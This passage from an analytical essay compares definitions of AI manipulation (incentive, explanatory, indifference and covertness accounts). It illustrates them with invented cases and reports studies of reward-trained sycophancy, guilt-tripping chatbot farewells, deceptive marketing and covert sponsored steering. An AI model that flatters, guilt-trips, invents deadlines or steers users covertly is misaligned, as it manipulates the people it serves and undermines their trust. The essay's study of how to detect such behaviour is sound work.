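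This is good evidence that ordinary training can turn an incentive into unprompted manipulation. It also supports Ward and colleagues on short horizons, since one or two turns were enough. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to show much more harm. The evidence is weaker because the researchers wrote the gameable users themselves. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real users are gameable, but in 2024 they had not tested how real users would rate these replies.

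### Feedback from real users

Later evidence fills part of that gap. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's behavioural tests had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the model. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

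In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That may well reduce flattery that people come to regret, but in the two-step example, the longer horizon made provocation rewarding. Carroll and colleagues had already described this irony on social media platforms, which considered long-term metrics partly to discourage clickbait.

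In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a Llama model on a prediction of whether real users would give a reply a heart, which they call a Love Reaction. With the heaviest weight on this reward, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, while the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much optimisation also produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so the model had learned a farewell that earned reward, much as the chatbot in case C did. This farewell is harmless enough, but it shows that real users' reactions can shape how a model says goodbye.

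Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more serious influence. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace her values or lead her to act against them. About 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set where users had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer and can supply the reward in training. It sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Disempowerment is broader than manipulation, since a user can hand over her decisions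 without any pressure. But the ratings suggest that the incentive Williams and colleagues built into their simulation also exists outside it.

### What the model can see

Whether a model singles people out seems to depend on what it knows about them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from none to half. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers vote on the answer.

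When users' goals were hidden from the model during training, it sided with all users more often. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training population, it endorsed people whom Reddit had judged to be at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking for honesty made little difference, as endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not. When training stated each user's goal, the model mostly targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. It endorsed validation-seekers almost every time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others.

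Flattering a user who wants candour may not raise the model's reward, but the model flatters her because flattery was rewarded across the training population. A definition based on whether influencing this particular user would have raised the reward may exclude her case, while one based on users in general would include it. The second is more useful to an assessor, who rarely knows whether a particular user would have rewarded the behaviour.

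Simulated populations may also give the wrong idea of how strong an incentive is. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less so. In conversations with humans, sycophancy on one side encouraged it on the other, but models became less sycophantic after simulated users became more so. Rates from simulated training are therefore a poor guide to rates in real use, even if the direction of the incentive is the same.

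An instruction to behave well does not necessarily cancel an incentive either. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and such behaviour appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. These models had a persuasive goal, so any manipulation was of the goal-only kind.

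### Incentives without manipulation, and the reverse

An incentive to manipulate is not sufficient for manipulation, because an undertrained system may never act on it and a well-trained one may have settled on another strategy that earns nearly as much reward. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, could only learn tactics that it first produced by chance. If an incentive were enough, almost any chatbot trained on human approval would count as manipulative before it produced any output. The definition at the start of this section avoids that result by requiring the system to influence someone.

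An incentive is also not necessary for manipulation, according to Carroll and colleagues. An untrained system with random settings could, by chance, produce the most manipulative message possible. That is too unlikely to worry an assessor, but imitation is common. In case F, the model copied its guilt trip from its training text. Training rewarded the guilt trip only in the sense that copying the text lowered the loss. The loss depended on how closely the model's words matched the text, not on how any reader felt. If lowering the loss were enough to make an output manipulative, everything the model learned to write would count, including recipes.

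The definition therefore excludes F and includes C, where the chatbot's remark about loneliness affects the departing user, whose feelings affect the rating. C is the definition's clearest success, because nobody asked for the remark and the assessor need not decide whether the chatbot meant it. Real chatbots are harder to classify, since developers usually train them first to imitate text and then to win approval. A chatbot may learn a guilt trip in the first stage and keep it through the second even if the second never reinforces it, so the assessor also needs to know why that output occurred.

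An assessor at the developer could start by giving the reward model two farewells that differ only in the remark about loneliness. If the one with the remark scores higher, training favours it. The result would not show whether the remark works through guilt or just sounds friendly, and an outside assessor with only the transcripts could not run the test. Carroll and colleagues warn that even with full access, it is often unclear which variables belong in the diagram, for example how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences.

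These gaps matter less for prevention. Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. A developer who finds that training gives a system an incentive to influence users' feelings therefore has reason to change the training, even before people agree on a definition of manipulation.

### Useful influence

Case E is a false positive. The student works better when she is confident, and her progress raises the tutoring system's reward, so the path from the system's decision to its utility runs through her state of mind, as it does for the provocative recommender. Hiding the incentive would stop the tutor from doing what she asked for.

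Some researchers accept this result and treat all intentional influence as manipulative, which Carroll and colleagues describe as the more conservative approach. By that standard, a good tutor would count as manipulative, as would a bad companion app. Others add conditions. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, propose that a technique is purposefully manipulative when the system gains reward, aims at the outcome in the functional sense, and acts in a way the person is largely unaware of. A tutor that explained its method to the student would not meet the last condition, so this definition could separate it from the companion app even if both had an incentive to influence people.

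### When the aim comes from the user

In case A, the user asks the model to guilt-trip an elderly relative for money. Carroll and colleagues set this kind of manipulation aside to concentrate on systems that manipulate without human intent. It is the clearest case of manipulation among the six, but the incentive definition can miss it. Suppose the developer trained the model with raters who read each draft and scored how well it followed the request. The model's reward then depended on the raters' scores and not on the relative's reaction, since nobody sent her the message. The model therefore had an incentive to please the raters but none to make the relative feel guilty.

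If the developer had instead asked users for ratings after they knew whether the money had arrived, a path would run through the relative's guilt, and the definition would count the same message as manipulation. It is hard to believe that the timing of other users' ratings determines whether the model manipulates her.

One fix is to put the user's gain in the utility node. The relative's guilt then lies on the path to the money, and the incentive is obvious. But the reward is no longer the model's, and the diagram shows only what the user wanted. A more accurate definition would count influence if training rewarded it or if it helps achieve a goal the prompt gave the model. The second condition covers case A. It also covers case B, where the company told the model to sell the fund, even if its developer never trained it on sales. An assessor can usually check this condition by reading the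 prompt, but she still needs to know about the training for case C, where no prompt gives the model such a goal.

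## Definitions based on why the behaviour occurs

An incentive-based definition can count the false deadline in case D as manipulation because training would have rewarded it, even though the model produced it by chance. Some stricter definitions count a behaviour as manipulation only if it occurs because of its effect on people.

### The explanatory condition

In "Manipulative Machines", Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson propose that a behaviour that influences someone manipulates them only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence them, or others like them, in that way. This condition doesn't require anyone to have intended or even noticed the influence.

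The condition excludes influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation. In one example, Jane, who is superstitious, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud influences her through an irrational belief, but it is not there because of its effect on Jane or people like her. If a child had smeared it on the pavement to watch superstitious people step around it, it would meet the condition. The stranger who reminded Daniel of his former partner does not meet it, because Daniel's reaction does not explain why the stranger looks that way.

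Advertising algorithms do meet the condition. When an algorithm shows someone an advertisement because it drew clicks from similar people, the advertisement's effect on those people helps to explain why it appears. The Cardiff University post gives the same kind of explanation for the imagined Instagram algorithm, which shows extreme videos partly because they tend to make people watch more of them than they would rationally have chosen to.

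The condition has to refer to people like the target because a trained system has often never interacted with the target before. The chatbot in case C learned from earlier users' ratings to say that it would be lonely. It may never have interacted with the user who is now trying to leave, but it makes the remark to her because of the effect the remark had on people like her.

This definition also handles Case A better than the incentive definition, which could miss the guilt-tripping message if training never rewarded its effect on the relative. The user asked for guilt because guilt tends to get money out of relatives. That tendency explains the message through the prompt, regardless of what the developer's raters scored.

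### Good influence with the same explanation

Much harmless influence also occurs because it works. Stop signs are red partly because red gets drivers' attention, and a teacher may repeat an explanation because it helped last year's class. The tutoring system in case E chooses exercises because they tend to build students' confidence. The explanatory condition is therefore necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so a definition that uses it also needs an account of what makes the influence bad.

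Pepp and colleagues add that the behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. In the Cardiff University post, bypassing reason is one example of making someone fall short of an ideal, so another account of the ideal could replace it. The explanatory condition would still exclude the mud and the stranger, but it cannot correct mistakes in the account used with it. For example, the tutor is a manipulator under this definition if building a student's confidence counts as bypassing her reasoning, and not otherwise.

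### The indifference view

Klenk locates what is wrong with manipulation in the explanation for how someone tries to influence another person. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the plainest statement of his indifference view, which defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. To reveal reasons is to show people why they have reason to do, believe or feel something. Someone who wants a friend to see a doctor could describe the symptoms that worry him because they give her a reason to go. If he instead picked whatever would get her to go, he would be manipulating her on Klenk's view.

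An earlier paper, Klenk's *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), states the view as a definition with two clauses. A manipulator M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S may have to do, think or feel it.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed any reasons to the target, though the manipulator need not consciously think this. Suppose a fraudster sends a parent a message that appears to come from their child in distress. Noggle's account counts this as manipulation because the fraudster is trying to cause a false belief. Klenk replies that hardly any fraudsters deceive people for its own sake. This one wants the money and would use any method that got it.

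The view concerns why someone chose a method of influence, which can differ from why they wanted to influence anyone. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, discusses organisations that publish information about how their algorithms work. An organisation may do this because it believes openness is right, and then have to choose between text and short videos. Even though its decision to be open was sincere, it manipulates people if it chooses videos to make a good impression, but not if it chooses them because they help people to understand the algorithm.

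Whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulation does not depend on its effect on the target. An honest attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulation even if it confuses everyone, and a careless attempt is manipulation even if it happens to reveal good reasons. Klenk calls this the narrow reading of his view and compares it to deception, since a deceiver can cause a true belief by accident. A critic might object that this definition considers only one of the two people involved. Klenk anticipates the objection in his earlier paper and replies that, under a good definition, targets could not undo manipulation by noticing it. He makes the same complaint against definitions based on hidden influence.

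### Functions in place of aims

The words "aims" and "disregards" suggest a mind. The early definition was explicitly about intentions, but Klenk now says the view can also apply to the function of a method. Klenk points out that people attribute goals to animals, automated systems and simple artefacts without implying that any of these have intentions. A subscription page that makes cancelling tiresome has the function of locking customers in, whether or not anybody designed it for that purpose.

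On the functional reading, a system manipulates if its method has the function of affecting people but not of revealing reasons to them. Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" prompt. The recommender behind it optimises for engagement, so influencing viewers is part of its function. But nothing in the system checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

Pepp and colleagues would agree with Klenk about the extremist video if it keeps people watching by bypassing their judgement, but would disagree about some other recommendations.

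| Why the prompt offers the video | Pepp and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises watch time, because viewers hate it but cannot look away | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| It maximises watch time, because viewers have a bicycle to mend and it shows them how | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| The system selects prompts that help viewers judge whether a video is worth watching | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation |
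| A software fault picked it at random, and it happens to hook the viewer | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

Klenk's definition and that of Pepp and colleagues classify the bicycle video recommendation differently. The viewer has a good reason to watch the video, and may even learn that reason from the title. But the system would have recommended anything else that held her attention for as long, so on Klenk's view the system is indifferent to her reasons and the recommendation is manipulative. On the view of Pepp and colleagues, it is not manipulative, because it does not bypass her judgement.

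### Honest help that works

The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win the election. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk suggests that she still acts manipulatively, because she cares only about whether her arguments work. Many people would probably say that her motives are poor but that her voters have nothing to complain about, since they heard good arguments and could judge them for themselves.

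Software that works like this politician is very common. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings, and it learns to give correct train times because users rate correct answers highly. It would have learned to give wrong ones if users had preferred them. Strictly applied, the indifference view implies that the chatbot manipulates users even when it tells them the correct time of the next train.

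Klenk raises this objection about commerce in his earlier paper, since sellers often have no interest in revealing buyers' reasons to them. He replies that an influence can be manipulative without being wrong all things considered. For example, parents manipulate young children who cannot yet follow the reasons for a rule, and he suspects this is often permissible.

This position is consistent, but it makes the definition much less useful for testing models. If almost everything a chatbot writes is manipulative, its manipulation rate will be close to 100% whether it gives train times or guilt-trips people, and an assessor will need some other concept to tell the two apart. The reply also fits awkwardly with Klenk's later work on designing AI systems that do not manipulate. There, Klenk concedes that his view may make generative AI necessarily manipulative and that this would not be at all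 helpful.

Part of the worry is that software may be unable to aim to reveal reasons. The earlier paper argues that most AI systems cannot understand causes, let alone what makes something a reason for something else, so machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. The functional reading avoids this problem because a method can have the function of revealing reasons even if the system does not understand them. For example, a developer could reward a chatbot when users can afterwards say what the evidence for an answer was and whether that evidence was good. Revealing reasons would then help to explain how the chatbot answers.

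Most developers, however, combine several rewards. If one reward favours sound evidence and another favours whatever users like, both may explain the same answer. Klenk's wording suggests that the answer is not manipulative if revealing reasons was decisive in choosing it. Pepp and colleagues require only that the influence partly explains the behaviour, so even a small contribution from users' susceptibility could make the answer manipulative, provided that it bypasses their judgement.

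Solving progressively harder problems gives the student in case E evidence that she is good at maths, which is a reason to be confident. On Klenk's view, the tutor does not manipulate her if it was built to give her that evidence. It does manipulate her if it chooses whichever order of exercises raises her confidence score, and would praise poor work if that raised the score further. Her request for more confidence makes no difference unless she also cared how she got it.

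### Imitated manipulation

The model in case F reproduces a guilt trip from its training text. People wrote guilt trips partly because they worked on readers like the target, so the effect of guilt on such people is part of how the model's sentence came about.

Whether this satisfies Pepp and colleagues' condition depends on which behaviour needs explaining. If it is guilt-tripping in general, its tendency to work helps explain why people wrote so much of it, and so why the model copied it. That tendency explains much less about why this particular model guilt-trips, because training would have taught it to copy the sentence just as readily if the sentence had affected no reader.

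Klenk (2022) meets a similar problem in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, where he gives an account of being manipulated rather than of manipulating. He argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". He borrows a case from the philosopher David Enoch in which a kidnapper holds a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. Her captivity led to this passion, but nobody would say that the passion is manipulated. According to Klenk, this is because it would also have developed in similar circumstances without the injustice, for instance if a snowstorm had trapped her in a house with a piano.

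The same kind of test gives two answers for case F, depending on whether the training text stays the same. If guilt trips had never worked on anyone but the training text were the same, the model would still have learned to write them. If people had not written guilt trips because they never worked, the model would have had no examples to learn from.

An assessor has more reason to keep the text fixed, because this isolates what the model's own training responded to. The guilt trip in F then lacks the required explanation and is not manipulation by the model. But this result depends on how the developer chose the text. If a charity trains a model only on the tenth of its old fundraising letters that raised the most money, the model still learns by imitation, but guilt-tripping letters are in its data because they worked on donors. Its guilt trips then have much the same explanation as the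 lonely farewell in C, with the choice of letters playing the role that ratings play there. Real training data fall between these cases, since developers filter their text in many ways and people copy popular writing more often.

Klenk seems to want his view to cover imitation. He counts it as an advantage that the view can include unwitting manipulation by "stochastic parrots", a term that describes language models as systems that stitch words together without regard to their meaning. He compares such models to bullshitters as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined them, people who speak without caring whether what they say is true.

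This is hard to reconcile with the first half of Klenk's definition, which requires influence aimed at a goal. A model trained only to predict text is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons, but also to whether it affects anybody. The comparison with bullshit has the same problem, since a human bullshitter usually wants to impress someone. On a strict reading, the indifference view therefore excludes case F as well. Klenk also described systems tuned to influence their users as a future possibility, but chatbots trained on user ratings already come close. His definition fits them much better than it fits models trained only to predict text.

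Imitation also makes case B less clear. The model may have invented the deadline because deadlines make people buy, or because the prompt called for sales copy and the sales copy in its training text is full of deadlines. Only the first explanation clearly satisfies the condition. A supporter of the condition could reply that the company's goal supplies what is missing in F, since the company asked for text that sells and the model produced a kind of text that exists because it sells. That reply is plausible for B, but it does not help when the prompt gives the model no goal.

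### Accidents and general tendencies

In case D, the false deadline did not appear because of its effect on readers, so it does not meet Pepp and colleagues' condition even if it bypasses readers' judgement. Klenk's view also excludes accidental influence, and this exclusion is the main advantage of both views over a definition that relies on incentive, covertness and harm.

But Klenk's view clearly excludes the false deadline in D only if the relevant function is that of the sentence or the tactic. Suppose the model in D was trained on user ratings, so that its writing as a whole could be said to have the function of winning approval. The false deadline would then be the output of a system that aims to affect people and is indifferent to their reasons, and Klenk's view would seem to include it. Klenk writes about the function of the chosen means, which favours the narrower interpretation.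 Similarly, a dent in a car does not have the function of making a profit just because the factory that built the car does.

Case C raises the opposite problem. Training on ratings gave the chatbot a general tendency to mention its loneliness, but the ratings may not explain a particular remark, because the chatbot might have made it even without that training.

A developer could estimate how likely that is. Suppose it trains one copy of the chatbot on the real ratings, and this copy mentions loneliness in 30 of every 100 farewells. It trains another copy on the same ratings shuffled at random among the conversations, so that no way of saying goodbye earns more than any other. That copy mentions loneliness in 5 of every 100. If the real ratings only ever added such remarks and never removed any, they account for 25 of the 30, and the probability that they explain any given remark is

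(0.30 − 0.05) / 0.30 ≈ 0.83.

In every 100 farewells, 25 contain a remark that is there because of the ratings, but nobody can say which 25. An assessor can still report how often the chatbot manipulates. If a user complains about one remark, the assessor can only say that the ratings probably caused it.

### Whether "function" brings intent back

Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention may suspect that a function is just a designer's intention. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because somebody designed it to do that. YouTube's recommender has the function of keeping people engaged because engineers chose engagement as its objective. If functions always come from designers, an assessor can only determine a method's function by asking what its designer intended.

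Functions can also come from selection. Nobody designed the heart, but its function is to pump blood, because hearts exist as a result of pumping blood having kept animals alive. A/B testing can give a web page a function in the same way, by keeping whichever version earns the most. In case C, the developer intended to get good ratings but had no view about farewells, and the remark about loneliness acquired its function because users rewarded it. The developer's aim explains why there was any selection, but not why this remark survived it.

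Klenk uses both kinds of function. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) describes the recommender's function in terms of what the system optimises for. But Klenk's paper on generative AI also mentions an artefact's use plan, roughly how its designers expect people to use it, which depends on someone's intentions. For unprompted manipulation, only the selected kind of function avoids this dependence on intentions.

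The function of a company's software may be a better guide than the company's intentions, even when those are on record. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that the people who built the site had asked themselves how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. Klenk thinks the link between such an intention and the site's influence on a particular user is tenuous and probably hard to discern, while the design's function is easier to establish.

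### Evidence for the explanation

These definitions depend on what caused the behaviour, which cannot be established from a transcript alone. Training records provide the most direct evidence. A developer can look up when the remark about loneliness first appeared, how users rated the conversations that contained it, and whether it became more common afterwards. If it was just as common before any training on ratings, the ratings probably do not explain it.

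Retraining gives better evidence because it changes only the suspected cause, as in the comparison with shuffled ratings. It still does not show whether users rewarded the remark out of guilt or because it was friendly. To find out, the developer could train another copy on ratings from people who only read the conversations and so were not leaving one themselves. If those readers reward the remark as much as departing users do, its friendly tone may be enough to explain the high ratings. If only departing users reward it, guilt is a more likely explanation, though they may also enjoy the remark more because it is addressed to them. Retraining a large model several times is expensive, so a developer may test a smaller one instead, which may not learn the same habits.

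An outside assessor can usually change only the prompts, as in the fundraising test for functional intent. The assessor cannot tell from the results of such tests whether a model learned a habit from ratings or from imitation.

Klenk instead suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating any discrepancy as a sign of indifference. He gives the example of a digital health assistant that responds to a user's purchases with "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". An assistant that aimed to reveal reasons might have mentioned how much salt was in the meal. The discrepancy is obvious here, but in less obvious cases the assessor needs her own view of what the user's reasons are. If she asks the model to write the comparison text, it may reproduce the habits she is trying to detect.

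The comparison also misses Gorin's politician, who Klenk thinks acts manipulatively. She would have given the same arguments if she had wanted to reveal reasons to her voters, so there is no discrepancy.

Another of Klenk's tests does classify the politician as manipulative. In *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, he considers notifications from the meditation app Headspace and asks whether its designers would still have chosen the notifications if these had revealed no reasons to be mindful. The paper says that "no" would indicate manipulation, but this looks like a slip, because his definition implies that "yes" would. The politician would have used her arguments even if they had revealed no reasons, as long as they won votes.

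To run this test on a chatbot, a developer would have to reward it for persuasive answers in a setting where good evidence is not the most persuasive, and see which kind of evidence it learns to give. If it stops giving good evidence, then it gave good evidence before because that was persuasive. But most systems trained for persuasiveness would probably also stop, including those that have only ever given users accurate answers.

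## Definitions based on covertness

On Klenk's indifference view, it makes no difference what the target notices. Many other writers think manipulation depends on exactly that, because they regard it as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give perhaps the most influential version. On their account, manipulation has three conditions:

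- The manipulator intentionally influences the target's decision-making.
- The influence is covert. The target is not conscious of it, and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.
- The influence works by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how she makes decisions.

Vulnerabilities include biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and individual traits or circumstances, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a doctor who advertises on a health website, but they would object to a psychiatrist whose advertisements reached people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when those people probably felt worst.

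In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk groups this account with theories that focus on intention. An assessor who wants to apply it to a chatbot could delete the word "intentionally", but "targeting" and "exploiting" a weakness also imply intent. If she deletes those words too, the definition covers influence that works through a weakness without the person noticing. The stranger would then have manipulated Daniel, provided Daniel didn't realise why he suddenly wanted to drink. The false deadline in case D would also count, since the reader doesn't know it is false.

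She can exclude both by adopting Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition, under which an influence targets a weakness only if the weakness helps explain why the influence occurs. Covertness cannot replace that condition because it concerns what the target knows, not why the influence occurs.

### What has to be hidden

Whether an influence is covert also depends on what the target has to be unaware of. Klenk asks whether this is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was generated. Carroll and colleagues add a fourth option, that the target is unaware a system is operating at all. Suppose that in case B the company's website introduces the model as an AI sales assistant for the fund, and the customer believes the deadline that the model has invented. The influence is then covert on some of these options and not on others.

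| What must be hidden | What the customer knows | Verdict on case B |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI is involved | She has read that the assistant is an AI | Not manipulation |
| The goal | She knows the assistant is there to sell the fund | Not manipulation |
| The psychological mechanism | She does not realise that false urgency is rushing her | Manipulation |
| How the model produced the sentence | She does not know that the model made up the deadline, or why | Manipulation |

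If the company instead presented the model as an impartial adviser, the goal would be hidden too, and a definition based on hidden goals would include the case.

A definition based on whether users know how the model produced a sentence is far too broad. Hardly any user knows this about anything a chatbot writes, so nearly all of its output would count as covert. Susser and colleagues seem to mean the mechanism of influence, since they call an influence hidden when the target is not conscious of the manipulator's strategy at the time. That reading gives the right result for B, although Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single reading suits every context.

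### Consent and resistance

The main argument for requiring covertness is that people cannot consent to an influence they do not notice, and may fail to resist it if it is unwelcome. Susser and colleagues think people are subject to countless influences without feeling constantly manipulated because they can usually reflect on an influence and allow for it. For example, a shopper who knows a salesman earns commission can discount his enthusiasm. If she doesn't know, she may act for reasons she would not recognise as her own. Susser and colleagues think this harms her autonomy even if she ends up with what she wanted.

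Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Even if they are right, the point about consent still holds, because an autonomous person cannot consent to something she doesn't know about.

Carroll and colleagues argue that awareness rules out manipulation. If a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when she meaningfully assents to it and coercion when she does not. This would give manipulation a clear boundary. But they also use Wood's definition of coercion, which requires that the person be left with only one acceptable choice. Someone can see exactly how another person is influencing her, dislike it, and still have more than one acceptable choice, so the influence would be neither persuasion nor coercion.

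### Influence in plain sight

In an example Klenk takes from Barnhill, an estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house will smell homely. The buyers know what the agent is doing. The smell gives them no reason to buy the house, so it is not rational persuasion, and they remain free to leave. A defender of the covertness definition could reply that the buyers don't know how much the smell is affecting them as they walk around. That is plausible, but if an influence is covert whenever people don't know the size of its effect, very few influences are overt.

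This defence does not work for subscriptions that companies make tiring to cancel. A customer who gives up on the fifth cancellation page knows what stopped her, but Klenk thinks the company manipulates her anyway. Susser and colleagues can deny this, since they say that some of these designs openly inconvenience users without manipulating them. The process is not coercive in Wood's sense either, because she could have continued. It seems reasonable to call it obstruction, and a regulator could ban it under that name.

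An obvious guilt trip is harder to reclassify. In another of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds that she would probably still cancel if Mike admitted what he was doing.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases like this the manipulator tries to hide the strategy and fails, but Mike does not seem to be hiding anything. Their account also implies that he has not manipulated Janice, even though her guilt made her do what he wanted. Similarly, a user in case C might recognise the remark about loneliness as a way of keeping her there, feel guilty, and stay another twenty minutes. A definition that excludes cases like hers misses much of what worries people about companion chatbots.

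### Legitimate influence that goes unnoticed

Covertness can also make a definition too broad. People often follow rules of thumb, such as choosing the option whose name they recognise, without consciously deliberating. Klenk points out that this can be rational when the familiar options tend to be the better ones, so prompting someone to use such a rule need not be manipulative.

The student in case E asked for more confidence, but may not know that the order of her exercises is producing it. If influence is covert when its mechanism is hidden, the tutor's influence is covert. Susser and colleagues can still avoid classifying it as manipulation, because their condition about vulnerabilities distinguishes nudges that exploit a weakness from nudges that correct one. They do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, but think putting healthier food at eye level plausibly is. The tutor corrects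 a weakness if the student had underestimated her ability. This result is sensible, but it comes from the condition about vulnerabilities rather than from the covertness condition.

### Who has to notice

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, targets could undo it just by noticing it. In *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, he imagines a car salesman who tries to sell a more expensive model by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think if they saw him in it. Under a covertness definition, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer recognises the appeal to his pride, perhaps by luck, even though the salesman's words and aim are the same. Klenk worries that targets would then seem to be at fault for not noticing, and that governments would educate the public when they should be regulating the manipulators.

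The policy worry is not decisive, because Susser and colleagues themselves propose limits on the data companies collect about people. To answer the rest of the objection, they could define manipulation as influence that the manipulator attempts to hide. Klenk says they reject this option, since they write that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. But they also write that "attempted covertness" is central to manipulation. The two statements are consistent if a salesman who fails to hide his strategy behaves manipulatively without manipulating anyone.

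Defining covertness as an attempt to hide the influence works for human manipulators, but such an attempt requires an intention, and the assessor removed intention from the definition so that she could apply it to chatbots. She is left with the target's actual unawareness, the version that Klenk's objection fits best. She could deal with lucky guesses by asking whether most people would notice the influence, but that is harder when a system tailors its messages to each user. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar problem in consumer law, where courts ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, but companies can now target a specific person at a specific time of day.

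### Measuring awareness

An assessor could ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but Carroll and colleagues argue that people may be mistaken about how the system works, which even its designers do not fully understand. They add that the question may prompt people to say yes, because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests (acquiescence bias). They suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system instead. But a user who knows very little about language models can still recognise a guilt trip.

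People's memories of whether they saw an AI label are also unreliable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a policy. Some participants saw no label identifying it as an AI, but 29.5% of them later remembered seeing one. Nearly all of them had realised they were talking to a chatbot, so they may have confused what they knew with what they had read.

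An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by revealing the hidden information to a random half of the participants and comparing how much each half's views change. This shows whether the information affects their views without relying on what they report noticing.

### What disclosure changes

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, used this method to study whether AI involvement matters. They showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

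Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested what happens when people know that a chatbot's goal is to persuade them. Their chatbot talked to each participant for two to six rounds, under instructions to argue from facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Only the notices around the conversation varied between participants.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
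|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A notice that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice may have made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. That awareness cannot explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues, because only 31% of the participants who were shown no author thought an AI had written the message. Hiding the AI's involvement seems to add little to its influence when the arguments are about policy.

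The chatbot's influence fell by half when a notice revealed its goal and instructions. Concealment may have accounted for less than half of the original influence, because the notice may have made people more resistant than working out the goal themselves would have. People who saw the notice reported arguing back more, though they were not significantly angrier. The notice also described the chatbot's method and its instruction to conceal the goal, so the experiment cannot show which piece of information reduced the influence.

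Participants who read the full notice, which revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than those who knew only that the chatbot was an AI. If manipulation requires the target to be unaware, the better-informed group should have given lower ratings, because they were harder to manipulate. Their higher ratings make more sense if participants were judging the attempt to manipulate, since the notice gave them evidence of it.

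Even an explicit warning may not show people how a chatbot is influencing them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies (2,012 participants) which found that chatbots could steer shoppers towards sponsored products largely without their noticing. In one condition, the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". They suggest that shoppers may have noticed the label without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. Susser and colleagues similarly think that a notice is not enough unless people understand who is manipulating them, how and why.

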